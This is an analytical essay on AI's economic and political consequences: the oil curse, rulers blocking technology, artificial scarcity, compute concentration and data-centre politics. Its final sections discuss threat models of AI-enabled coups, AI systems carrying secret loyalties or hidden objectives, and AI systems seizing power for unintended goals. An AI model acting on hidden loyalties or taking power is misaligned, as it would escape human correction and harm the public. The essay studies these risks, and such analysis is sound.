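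Measuring oil dependence by oil exports as a share of GDP has a flaw, however. Suppose a country exports £10 billion of oil and produces £90 billion of other goods, so the share is 10 percent. If a dictator ruins half of the rest of the economy, the share rises to 18 percent, although the country has no more oil than before. Bad government can therefore cause dependence on oil as well as result from it.

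Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid such problems in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by comparing each country with itself as its resource income rose and fell. This controls for lasting differences between countries, such as those between Norway and Saudi Arabia. Their data ran to 2006 and in some cases went back to 1800. They found no general tendency for resources to make countries more authoritarian, and some of their results pointed towards more democracy.

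Andersen and Ross (2012) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the relationship between oil and democracy changed during the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over their oil industries and began to collect the money themselves. They found that oil hindered moves to democracy only after these takeovers, a change that a long historical average would hide.

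Even the later pattern has exceptions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America were on average more democratic than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there were more likely to democratise if they had oil. The evidence best supports the claim that oil money paid directly to an authoritarian government can help it survive, and gives much less support to the claim that oil turns established democracies into dictatorships.

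Governments often receive oil revenue directly from foreign buyers, but AI profits go first to private companies, as a large share of oil profits did before the 1970s. A government that could not tax or own those companies would depend on their cooperation.

### Norway, Alaska and the Gulf

Four oil producers show how much can depend on the institutions that existed before the money came.

| Place | Institutions before the oil money | What residents received |
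|---|---|---|
| Norway | Stable democracy, competent officials, little corruption | Public services, backed by a state fund worth over $300,000 per person in 2025 |
| Alaska | Elected state government under the US constitution | A yearly cash dividend from a state fund |
| Oman | A sultan with nearly unlimited power | Rapidly expanding public services |
| Equatorial Guinea | A dictatorship | Very little outside the president's circle |

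Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, more than sixty years before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. This is encouraging for countries that are democratic now, but offers little to those that would have to build democratic institutions while the money was arriving.

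Alaska's voters have kept their dividend since 1982, but its size is less secure. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half during a budget shortfall, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he could. Alaskans could fight over the money in elections and in court, but neither guaranteed them a particular amount.

A state can live on oil and still look after its people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little above $8,000 a year, and neither was a democracy. Yet child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's figures.

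Drago and Laine take the comparison from Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a rebellion and spent heavily on public services. As in nineteenth-century Germany, people who could threaten the regime received welfare but little political power.

Drago and Laine doubt that this would work with AI. A ruler who shares out of fear can stop when the fear passes, and AI surveillance and armed drones could end that fear for good. Kuwait shows how weak political rights can be even where welfare is generous. Its citizens had elected a parliament since 1963, with interruptions, but in 2024 the emir dissolved the parliament and suspended it for up to four years.

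The Gulf monarchies also cast doubt on the idea that useful work earns people rights, since citizenship matters more there. In Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up most of the population and do most of the private-sector work, yet they have few political rights and can lose their residence permits. Citizens receive most of the benefits even though the economy depends much less on their labour.

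### Do people have to be useful to keep their share?

Rich democracies already support many people whose work they do not need. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) point to large transfers to the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly. They write that it may be too fatalistic to assume such support must end when labour loses its value. OECD countries spend roughly 8 percent of GDP on public pensions alone. These transfers are strong evidence against the simple claim that governments support only people who bring in revenue.

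Democracies support pensioners, but this is weaker evidence of what governments would do in a fully automated economy. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and most of them worked and paid taxes for decades. The workers who pay for their pensions expect to grow old themselves, whereas the owner of a thousand robots may not expect to become poor. People disabled from birth are a better test, because many have never worked and could not threaten anyone. Democracies do support them, though often not generously. But they are a small minority with relatives who vote and pay taxes, and supporting nine tenths of the population would cost far more.

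Trammell and Ho describe how such transfers could last even if only the rich paid for them. If one wealthy person cheats on taxes, the others' taxes fund a legal system that forces the cheat to pay. Everyone complies because they expect the others to enforce the rules. But Trammell and Ho warn that a shock or a new agreement among the wealthy could upset this arrangement. The arrangement also depends on courts still being able to compel the largest owners of AI to obey.

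A second reply is that voting rights do not depend on having a job. No modern democracy takes the vote away at retirement, and a law that gives every adult a vote would still apply if wages fell. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that elites cannot take votes back, because people are harder to exclude once they have the vote and their own parties. If elections still decided who governed, a majority without wages could vote for much higher taxes on machines.

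But governments have taken votes away. France introduced universal male suffrage after the revolution of 1848, then took the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850. Southern US states excluded most Black citizens from voting between about 1890 and 1908, even though landowners still relied heavily on their labour. Doing valuable work therefore doesn't guarantee people the vote, and they could keep it even if their work were no longer needed. The reply is convincing about the law, but it assumes that nobody would seize power by force and that elected politicians would still control the police, the army and the AI systems that ran them, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

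The last reply is that a rich enough economy could support everyone with a small share of its output, and owners who cared only slightly about other people might willingly give up that share. This is a good answer to the fear that a government could not afford to support everyone, at least for goods that machines can make.

However, a government that can afford to be generous won't necessarily be. In 2024, rich donor countries spent about 0.33 percent of their national income on foreign aid, less than half the United Nations target of 0.7 percent. The comparison with a country's own poor is imperfect, because people may feel stronger obligations to their compatriots than to foreigners. But the same countries spend around 8 percent of GDP on pensions, and pensioners, unlike aid recipients, can vote their governments out.

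## Would those who profit from scarcity try to preserve it?

Even a government that wants to share cheap goods may face opposition from people whose income or authority depends on those goods being scarce. Owners of well-located land have little to fear from abundance, since nobody can make more of it. Most others who benefit from scarcity rely on the law to preserve it. A patent holder can forbid copies for about twenty years. Roughly a fifth of American workers hold a government licence for their occupation, up from about a twentieth in the early 1950s, and licensing rules can keep out machines as well as unqualified people. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, made a gross profit of about 75 cents on each dollar of sales in its 2025 financial year, and plentiful rival chips would reduce that margin.

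Officials who ration things can profit too. In 1974 the economist Anne Krueger estimated that import licences and other permits had created rents worth 7.3 percent of India's national income in 1964. Firms competed for the permits by lobbying and bribing officials.

Economists call scarcity artificial when law, monopoly or agreement holds back supply that someone could cheaply provide. Many people would like to hold back supply, but few can do it without a government's help.

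### Why would a ruler refuse to get richer?

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, conclude that rulers block progress mainly when it would make them easier to remove. Otherwise, a group strong enough to block a technology should also be strong enough to allow it and tax the gains, but nobody can credibly promise to compensate rulers after they have lost power.

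In their model, a technology multiplies output by α (alpha), and the ruler taxes a fixed share of output. Citizens can replace the ruler at a cost that varies with circumstances. As a share of output, this cost averages µ (mu) if the ruler has adopted the technology and γµ if not. The multiplier γ (gamma) is above one when new technology weakens the ruler, for example by enriching a rival class or bringing discontented workers together in cities. Blocking has a price too, because citizens know that any successor would adopt the technology and make them richer. The ruler's chances of keeping power are:

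after adopting: ½ + µ

after blocking: ½ + γµ − (α − 1)

Calculated chances above 1 count as certainty. The ruler adopts the technology if α times the first chance is at least as large as the second. The table assumes that the technology raises output by 10 percent and that γ is 3, and it shows expected revenue as a multiple of the ruler's present revenue.

| Ruler's advantage, µ | Chance of keeping power: adopt / block | Expected revenue: adopt / block | Choice |
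|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% / 40% | 0.55 / 0.40 | Adopt |
| 0.2 | 70% / 100% | 0.77 / 1.00 | Block |
| 0.35 | 85% / 100% | 0.94 / 1.00 | Block |
| 0.5 | 100% / 100% | 1.10 / 1.00 | Adopt |

Rulers block new technology when they have some advantage over their rivals but could lose power if things change. Rulers with no advantage have to modernise to survive, and those who are completely secure can modernise without risk.

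A foreign threat can change the decision. Suppose a neighbour has a 50 percent chance of conquering the country if it stays backward and a 45 percent chance if it modernises. The ruler with an advantage of 0.35 now adopts, because the expected payoff is 0.51 from adopting and 0.50 from blocking.

Larger gains also discourage blocking. In this version of the model, no ruler in the table would block a technology that doubled output, because even a 50 percent chance of collecting twice the revenue is worth as much as keeping the old revenue for certain. But rulers may have other income that technology does not raise. If a ruler collects 10 in taxes and 90 in rent from land, doubling output raises the total only from 100 to 110. If adopting the technology also cut the chance of keeping power from 100 to 70 percent, expected income would fall to 77. Rulers who get most of their income from scarcity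 rents therefore have more reason to block than those who rely on taxes.

### Railways and revolution

Acemoglu and Robinson use the model to interpret the uneven spread of industry in nineteenth-century Europe. The figures below, from the historian Paul Bairoch, show industrial output per person, with Britain in 1900 set at 100.

| | 1800 | 1860 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 16 | 64 | 115 |
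| Germany | 8 | 15 | 85 |
| Austria-Hungary | 7 | 11 | 32 |
| Russia | 6 | 8 | 20 |

Emperor Francis I of Austria refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". His officials feared that factories would create a revolutionary working class, and large-scale support for industry came only after the revolution of 1848. Russia's Nicholas I had similar fears. After Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, his successor freed the serfs and built railways, partly because backwardness had left the country open to attack. Industry grew quickly and, as the old elite had feared, so did the urban unrest that led to the revolution of 1905.

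Aristocrats in both empires drew large rents from peasants who owed them labour, and could lose everything if they lost power. British landowners were safer because the House of Lords protected their interests, many had money in trade, and they gave up power slowly over a century. They did little to start the industrial revolution but did not resist it. Prussia's landowners opposed industry at first, but their attitude began to change in the 1850s as they formed an alliance with industrialists. The German Empire, founded in 1871, then gave Prussia enough votes in the upper house to block laws the landowners disliked, and they later won tariffs on imported grain.

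This history fits the model but is only a weak test of it. Nobody measured how secure these elites felt, and it is easy to call the British elite secure once we know that they did not block industry. Acemoglu and Robinson describe their interpretations as speculative. They also overstate Russia's resistance when they write that it built only one railway line under Nicholas. Russia opened a short line to Tsarskoye Selo in 1837 and a line between St Petersburg and Moscow, which Nicholas had ordered, in 1851.

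Unlike railways, AI could make a government harder to remove, by replacing soldiers and officials who might disobey. In the model, γ would then be below one, and no ruler would block the technology. Such a government would have more to fear from other people's use of AI. After 1868, Japan's rulers brought in Western technology but left much of it to a few wealthy families with close ties to the government. A government could likewise welcome AI but restrict who may use it.

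### What became of earlier restrictions?

Recorded music is the clearest case of a good that people could suddenly copy for free. American recorded-music revenue fell from $14.6 billion in 1999, when the file-sharing service Napster appeared, to less than $7 billion in 2014. Record companies had Napster shut down and took legal action against about 35,000 people, but other services replaced it.

Record companies did better once they offered something more convenient than piracy. Worldwide recorded music revenue rose from $14 billion in 2014 to $29.6 billion in 2024, when 69 percent of it came from streaming, according to *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry* (Rechardt, 2025). Rechardt, a lawyer for the industry's trade body, credits the licensing of new services. By 2025, 837 million people were using paid subscriptions (Music Business Worldwide, *Global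 recorded music revenues hit $31.7B in 2025, up 6.4% YoY*, 2026).

Copyright survived, but the price of music fell sharply. A month of unlimited listening costs about as much as a single album did in 1999, and each extra song costs the subscriber nothing. Adjusted for inflation, American revenue from recorded music in 2024 was still more than a third below its peak. Companies can keep charging for something that costs nothing to copy, but illegal copies limit how much they can charge.

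The patents on HIV drugs did far more harm. In 2000, a year's treatment with three drugs cost more than $10,000, which most Africans who needed it could not afford. India at that time granted patents only on ways of making medicines, not on the medicines themselves. In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered the same kind of treatment to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 a year. Two months later, after worldwide protests, 39 drug companies dropped a lawsuit against a South African law that allowed cheaper imports. By 2023 the Global Fund, which buys medicines for poor countries, was paying less than $45 a year for a better combination. About 31.6 million people were receiving treatment by the end of 2024, many of them with donors' money.

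Patents stayed in force in the United States, where the leading brand's list price is more than $40,000 a year. Income from sales there helps cover the fixed cost of developing drugs, which a price of $45 a year would not. Poor countries had contributed very little of that income, so ending the restriction there saved millions of lives with little loss of research funding.

Limits on building homes last longer because many voters gain from them. Homeowners worry about traffic, light and pressure on local schools, but scarcity also raises the value of what they own. In 2016 Auckland, New Zealand, allowed denser housing on about three quarters of its residential land, and annual approvals for new homes roughly doubled within five years. Ryan Greenaway-McGrevy of the University of Auckland estimated that six years after the change, rents for three-bedroom homes were 26 to 33 percent lower than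 they would otherwise have been. Other economists dispute how many of the extra approvals the change caused. The national government had merged the area's eight councils into one in 2010, which made it harder for a single wealthy suburb to keep new housing out.

### Abundance under licence

The American writer Peter Frase imagined an entire economy that worked like the music business. In *Four Futures* (2011), an essay for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, he assumed that machines could do all the work, then asked whether energy and materials would be plentiful and whether everyone would have an equal claim to them.

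| | Plentiful resources | Scarce resources |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Communism: people take what they want and work only for pleasure | Socialism: everyone receives an equal right to use resources, within a plan |
| Hierarchy | Rentism: goods are easy to make, but people must pay for permission | Exterminism: the rich wall themselves off from people they no longer need, and may finally kill them |

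Frase calls these simplified types and expects real societies to fall between them. Rentism bears most directly on whether people would preserve scarcity. He illustrates it with the replicator from *Star Trek*, a machine that makes any object on request. Under rentism, a company licenses the machine, and the user also pays a fee for each design, even one for a cup of tea. Copying the machine for a neighbour is a crime. In a later blog post, *We Have Always Been Rentiers*, Frase (2013) stresses that such a system needs a state to define and enforce property rights. Design ownership would therefore depend on political support, as the earlier restrictions did.

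Frase sees a flaw in this economy. People would need money for the fees, but few would have jobs. Some would design or advertise products, argue over licences in court or guard the owners' property, but machines could take over much of that work too. The owners as a group would need their customers to have an income, perhaps a guaranteed one funded by taxes, but each owner would prefer the others to pay the tax. Owners could also sell mainly to one another, so rentism might survive weak demand, though people who owned nothing would be very poor.

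Frase says less about another weakness, which is that patents expire. If the law stayed as it is, people could use any invention more than about twenty years old without paying, including most medicines and household goods. They could live fairly well on old designs unless a few companies also controlled the machines, chips or materials needed to make them. Copyright lasts much longer, usually until seventy years after the author's death, but a protected design is easier to replace than a raw material such as copper. Control of hardware would therefore support rentism better than control of designs.

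### Restrictions on AI in 2026

Some present rules could grow into a system like Frase's, though most also have a reasonable public purpose. In August 2025, Illinois banned the use of AI to provide therapy, with fines of up to $10,000, but let licensed therapists use it for administrative work. An association of social workers, whose members may gain from less competition, supported the law. But chatbots have also given dangerous advice to people in crisis, who can't easily judge its quality. One way to tell the motives apart is to ask whether a rule would allow a machine that proved safer than a human. A safety standard would allow it, while a rule that reserves the work for people would keep it out and leave patients paying for a therapist's time.

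In June 2025, a US judge ruled in a copyright case that the AI company Anthropic could legally train its models on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. That September, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. Authors have a good argument for payment, because someone has to cover the cost of writing new books. But a requirement to license all training material would be easier for a large company to afford than for a new competitor, so it could protect the biggest AI firms as well as authors.

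The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. The government says it wants to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons and surveillance. Nvidia has lobbied against the limits because they reduce its sales, so protecting its profits is hardly their purpose. Anthropic has supported them on security grounds, but American AI companies also benefit if Chinese rivals have less computing capacity. Chip restrictions can therefore let some companies profit from scarcity even when that isn't the aim.

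The most sweeping proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced on March 25, 2026. It would stop the construction and expansion of data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe, share its economic gains with workers, and protect the environment and household electricity bills (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026)). It would also ban exports of AI computing equipment to countries without equivalent laws.

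The bill has made little progress. The Senate version went to committee in March and the House version on June 24, and LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists no action on either since. All 15 House sponsors are Democrats. According to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, opponents in both parties worry about losing ground to China.

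If the moratorium passed, owners of existing data centres could earn more, since demand for computing would keep growing while supply did not. But the sponsors want to weaken those owners. Office of Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* quotes the senator's objection to letting a few billionaires make decisions that will reshape the economy and democracy. The bill would work rather like a strike, holding up production until the owners accepted terms for sharing the gains. Citizens may have more power to do this now than after automation has made their work unnecessary.

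States have gone further than Congress. On July 14, New York became the first to pause large data centres statewide, for up to a year, while it wrote rules to protect the environment and the grid (ABC11, 2026, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*). The order covers projects that need more than 50 megawatts, and projects needing over 12,000 megawatts were seeking grid connections there (Data Center Watch, 2026, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*). In early December, a stricter bill was on its way to the governor (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*). Oregon's governor asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls a de facto moratorium.

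Local bans on data centres have hardly slowed construction so far. According to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*, the research firm SemiAnalysis checked the projects in areas covered by more than 300 local moratoriums and found that only three were likely to be late. Those three account for 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts planned in those areas. Companies expect to open 38 gigawatts of data centres in 2027. Most of the bans did not cover the project's site, permit or timing. SemiAnalysis's count leaves out a pause on permits in Texas, so it may understate the total delay.

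### What limits blocking?

Competition between states makes it harder to preserve scarcity by blocking new technology. A country that stops building data centres may see them built elsewhere, and fear of a stronger neighbour could push a government to adopt AI, as it pushed Russia to build railways. Rivals can also undercut a monopoly, as India did with HIV drugs. But states sometimes agree to limit this competition. World trade rules required India to start granting patents on medicines in 2005, which made newer drugs harder to copy. If the few countries that can make advanced chips agreed to restrict them, buyers would have no other supplier.

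Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what AI companies can charge, much as piracy limited the price of music. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight reasoning model in January 2025. A company can stop releasing new models, but it can't recall copies that people already have. Users still need chips and electricity to run them, so open models do less to weaken those who control hardware. People can also remove an open model's safeguards against misuse, which gives governments a public-interest reason to restrict the most dangerous models.

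Voters who want cheaper goods are a less reliable check. Suppose a restriction costs 50 million customers £2 a year each and gives 1,000 owners an extra £100,000 each. The totals are equal, but only the owners have much reason to hire a lobbyist. Customers are more likely to organise when a restriction threatens their lives or takes a large part of their income, as high rents do.

Cheaper AI can also conflict with other things voters want to be cheap. In North Carolina, the utility Duke Energy expects data centres and other large users to account for more than 80 percent of new electricity demand, and the state's attorney general argues that households shouldn't pay for the extra infrastructure. In November the US Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance an energy bill that would make developers cover the power and grid costs of their data centres (Greenwood, 2026, *Senators who voted against data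 centers paying own energy bills*). The vote only opened debate, and the bill covers much else. If it became law, the charge could protect households from higher bills without limiting how much computing capacity companies may build.

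## Could a small group take control during the transition?

A company that profits from scarcity usually needs a government to enforce it. A group that controlled the most capable AI might not need a government's cooperation, because it could seize the government or become too rich for any government to restrain. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks this among the world's most pressing problems, although it calls the purely economic routes "quite speculative".

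### From owning machines to holding power

Owning productive machines does not automatically bring political power. Wealth, public office, armed force and popularity are separate sources of power, and today they mostly belong to different people. Michael Bloomberg spent more than $1 billion of his own money on the 2020 US presidential race and won only American Samoa. Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia when the police arrested him in 2003, and he spent ten years in prison.

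People can convert one kind of power into another, for instance by paying for a politician's campaign, but other people have to cooperate, and some refuse. Advanced AI could make this easier, because the same systems might earn money, draft laws, guard buildings and persuade voters.

Economic power is also fairly dispersed. According to 80,000 Hours, Walmart has the largest revenue of any company, $680 billion, or about 0.6 percent of world output. Even that overstates Walmart's share, since revenue includes the cost of goods it buys from suppliers. The largest national economy, the United States, produces about a quarter of world output.

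### Who controls the computing power?

A monopoly on advanced AI could change these proportions. 80,000 Hours estimates that about half of world output, some $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. A single supplier of AI that replaced much of this labour could collect trillions. Competing suppliers would have to charge much less, so how much any one company could collect depends largely on how many have enough compute to compete.

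Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone held roughly a quarter. But owners rent much of their capacity to others. The next table uses figures from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) to show how much compute the leading developers used. It counts compute as the equivalent number of H100 chips, and the last column uses Epoch AI's estimate that the equivalent of 16 million H100s was running worldwide.

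| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 | Share of the world's running AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11 percent |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10 percent |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7 percent |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6 percent |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 4 percent |

These figures are rough. Google DeepMind's could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it may have used more than OpenAI. Either way, no developer used much more than a tenth of the total. Much of the rest went to cloud customers, Chinese companies, and the systems Google and Meta use to choose which ads and posts to show.

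OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A cloud company could in principle cut off a tenant that tried to seize power, but contracts limit that option in practice. 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026), a Taiwanese business report, describes Google's agreement to supply Anthropic with up to a million chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis criticised Google for not including a right to take the chips back, which left Google short of capacity to train its own models.

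The companies that rent computing power to AI developers also invest in them. *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (Siegler, 2026) reports that large technology companies hold growing, though not controlling, stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. Siegler interprets these stakes as a hedge in case the companies' own AI work falls behind. The number of developers therefore overstates how independent they are of one another.

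Compute could become more concentrated soon. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, predicts that OpenAI and Anthropic will control most of the available AI compute by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He expects them to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, with new chips three to five times as powerful per watt as the previous generation. Taking half of new capacity could bring their share of the total close to half but never above it, so his forecast also requires them to take more than half later or to get more than their share of the newest chips.

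Their spending is growing fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on computing and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year. Yet Anthropic's spending, at an annual rate of about $40 billion, is still less than 0.04 percent of world output.

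### Governments that depend on a few suppliers

A company doesn't have to be large to gain influence over a government that cannot do without its product. In 2022 Ukraine's army relied on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Musk's SpaceX. Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, so a private citizen in effect decided whether a military operation could go ahead.

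AI could create a deeper dependence, because officials would use it to think as well as to communicate. 80,000 Hours imagines a US government in the 2030s that relies on one company's models for security, data analysis and advice. When the president proposes blocking that company's merger, official economic models forecast collapse and the proposal is dropped. Voters who ask their own AI assistants also hear persuasive arguments for the merger. The scenario assumes that nobody discovers the models' bias toward the company.

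Rival suppliers make such a bias easier to find, because officials can ask several models the same question. The US Defense Department gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (now SpaceXAI) in 2025. A government that keeps several suppliers can replace one that makes demands. It would lose much of this protection if one company's models became far better than the others.

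### What AI money bought in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors have also tried to influence who writes the rules. Much of the money they spend on this goes to super PACs, American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, with $50.2 million going to help Democrats and $28.8 million to help Republicans.

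Two networks supplied most of the money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, which gave $20 million to a related non-profit, as Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports.

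The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for a House seat. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat did not give Leading the Future an ally.

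By autumn, the industry had become a liability to candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. In the largest of these races, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres influenced important races as Democrats won control of Congress.

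White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted the results for AI and cryptocurrency groups together. The side they backed lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. Cryptocurrency groups spent more than twice as much as AI groups, so this figure is weaker evidence about AI groups than it seems.

These defeats are good evidence that money cannot easily buy an election when voters care about the issue and dislike the donor, but weaker evidence about donors' influence after the election. White found that most of the contests the two industries spent money on were safe bets, and she thinks they spent it there to buy or reward loyalty. Industry donors also gave directly to people already in power. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*, part of White's tracker, lists $42 million from AI industry sources for President Trump.

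The companies could have afforded to spend more. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic alone spends more on computing in a day than all the AI super PACs spent on these races. If the industry became much richer and united behind one set of demands, it could try to influence elections on a far larger scale.

### Coups without soldiers

Someone who can't win an election could try to take power by force, but this has always required other people's help, or at least their inaction. 80,000 Hours notes that only ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. They succeeded because the rest of the army did not stop them. Plotters in such cases try to convince everyone else that resistance is hopeless.

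South Korea shows how reluctant subordinates can stop a leader. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Members got in and voted to end martial law within about three hours. The Constitutional Court, which later removed Yoon from office, gave some of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. It describes three dangers. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them rather than the law. Developers could give AI systems secret loyalties that persist after a government or army has adopted them. And a few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion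 or cyberattacks.

The argument about soldiers applies only after armed forces have handed a great deal of control to AI, not when they just use it for tasks like writing memos. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, though according to 80,000 Hours the examples so far are basic and easy to detect. Detection should improve too, but auditors would need access to the models and to AI nearly as good as the developer's.

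80,000 Hours also observes that mature democracies almost never have coups. This is partly because a coup requires so many people to cooperate, so the record is a poor guide to a future with automated armies.

### Companies, states or AI systems?

The group that gained power might run a company or a state. AI systems might also take power for themselves if they pursued goals their developers had not intended and could no longer correct.

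| Possible holder | Present advantage | What it lacks | Who could resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | The best models and the people who build them | Legal authority and armed force | Governments, rivals, cloud providers, its own staff |
| Leaders of a state | Police, soldiers, taxes and the law | Advanced AI that obeys them personally | Courts, parliaments, officials, other states |
| AI systems with their own goals | Access to whatever people connect them to | Secure control of hardware and electricity | People who can still switch them off, other AI systems |

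A country's leaders are closest to being able to take control, because they already command armed force and can order companies to cooperate. A president who wanted to stay in office illegally would still need AI that someone else had built, and an AI company's chief executive would need an army, so the two could work together.

Measures that stop one group from taking control can make it easier for another. Stricter government control of AI companies would make a corporate takeover harder, but 80,000 Hours warns that it could also make it easier for government officials to seize power. Similarly, a single national AI project would end the commercial race that gives companies a reason to neglect safety, but whoever ran the project would have no domestic rival.

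The danger that AI systems might turn on them may deter some people from using those systems in a coup. Anyone who tried it anyway would remove the human soldiers and officials who could otherwise have stopped the machines. Power could also pass to AI systems without a coup, through the slow loss of citizens' leverage described earlier.

### Why the speed of the lead matters

If AI spreads slowly, rivals, courts and voters have time to respond. Fast progress is more dangerous because a short lead in time can become a large lead in ability. A developer six months ahead of its nearest rival would have systems 1.4 times as capable if AI's abilities doubled every year, but 64 times as capable if they doubled every month.

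A six-month lead may not last. If progress levels off at some ceiling, as Ord expects, the rival reaches the same level six months later. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to use those months to do something others could not undo, such as taking control of an army or stopping rivals from getting chips.

Outgrowing everyone else would take much longer. Suppose one country or company grows by 30 percent a year while the rest of the world grows by 3 percent. If its share of world output starts at S, then after t years:

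share / (1 − share) = S / (1 − S) × (1.30 / 1.03)^t

The shares stop changing once the rest of the world gets the same technology and also grows by 30 percent. The table shows the shares at that point.

| Years until others catch up in growth | Country that starts with 25 percent | Company that starts with 0.6 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 percent | 0.8 percent |
| 3 | 40 percent | 1.2 percent |
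| 5 | 52 percent | 1.9 percent |
| 10 | 77 percent | 5.8 percent |
| 20 | 97 percent | 39 percent |

A country as large as the United States would need to keep its technology to itself for about five years to produce half of the world's output, and an ordinary company would need more than twenty. A company with a monopoly on AI could grow much faster than 30 percent at first, but only by selling its services widely, which would make its customers grow faster too. 80,000 Hours adds that anyone trying to outgrow the world would have to give up some of the gains from trade and stop the technology from leaking.

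Speed also weakens elections, because Americans choose a president only every four years and a lot could change in that time if AI compressed decades of progress into it. So far, AI's contribution to AI research is not clearly self-sustaining, which makes it less likely that a small group will gain a sudden lead in the near future but doesn't rule it out.

### What keeps power divided?

Competition among the leading developers is the best evidence against an imminent takeover. Their positions can change quickly. In July, according to 台灣產經新聞網, SemiAnalysis called OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly, ranked Google fifth, and thought Meta could overtake Google within six months. Google has since released Gemini 4, so that ranking is already dated.

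The best open-weight models, which Chinese companies make, are some months behind the best closed ones. How much this lag matters depends on the speed of progress. Six months hardly matters when abilities double every year, but it would matter a great deal if they doubled every month. Companies can also keep their strongest models for internal use, so comparisons of released models may understate the leaders' advantage.

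States have a long record of overruling powerful companies. In 1911 the US Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil, which had once refined about 90 percent of the country's oil. In 2020 Chinese regulators blocked the financial company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to start, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them. In early 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic challenged the label in court.

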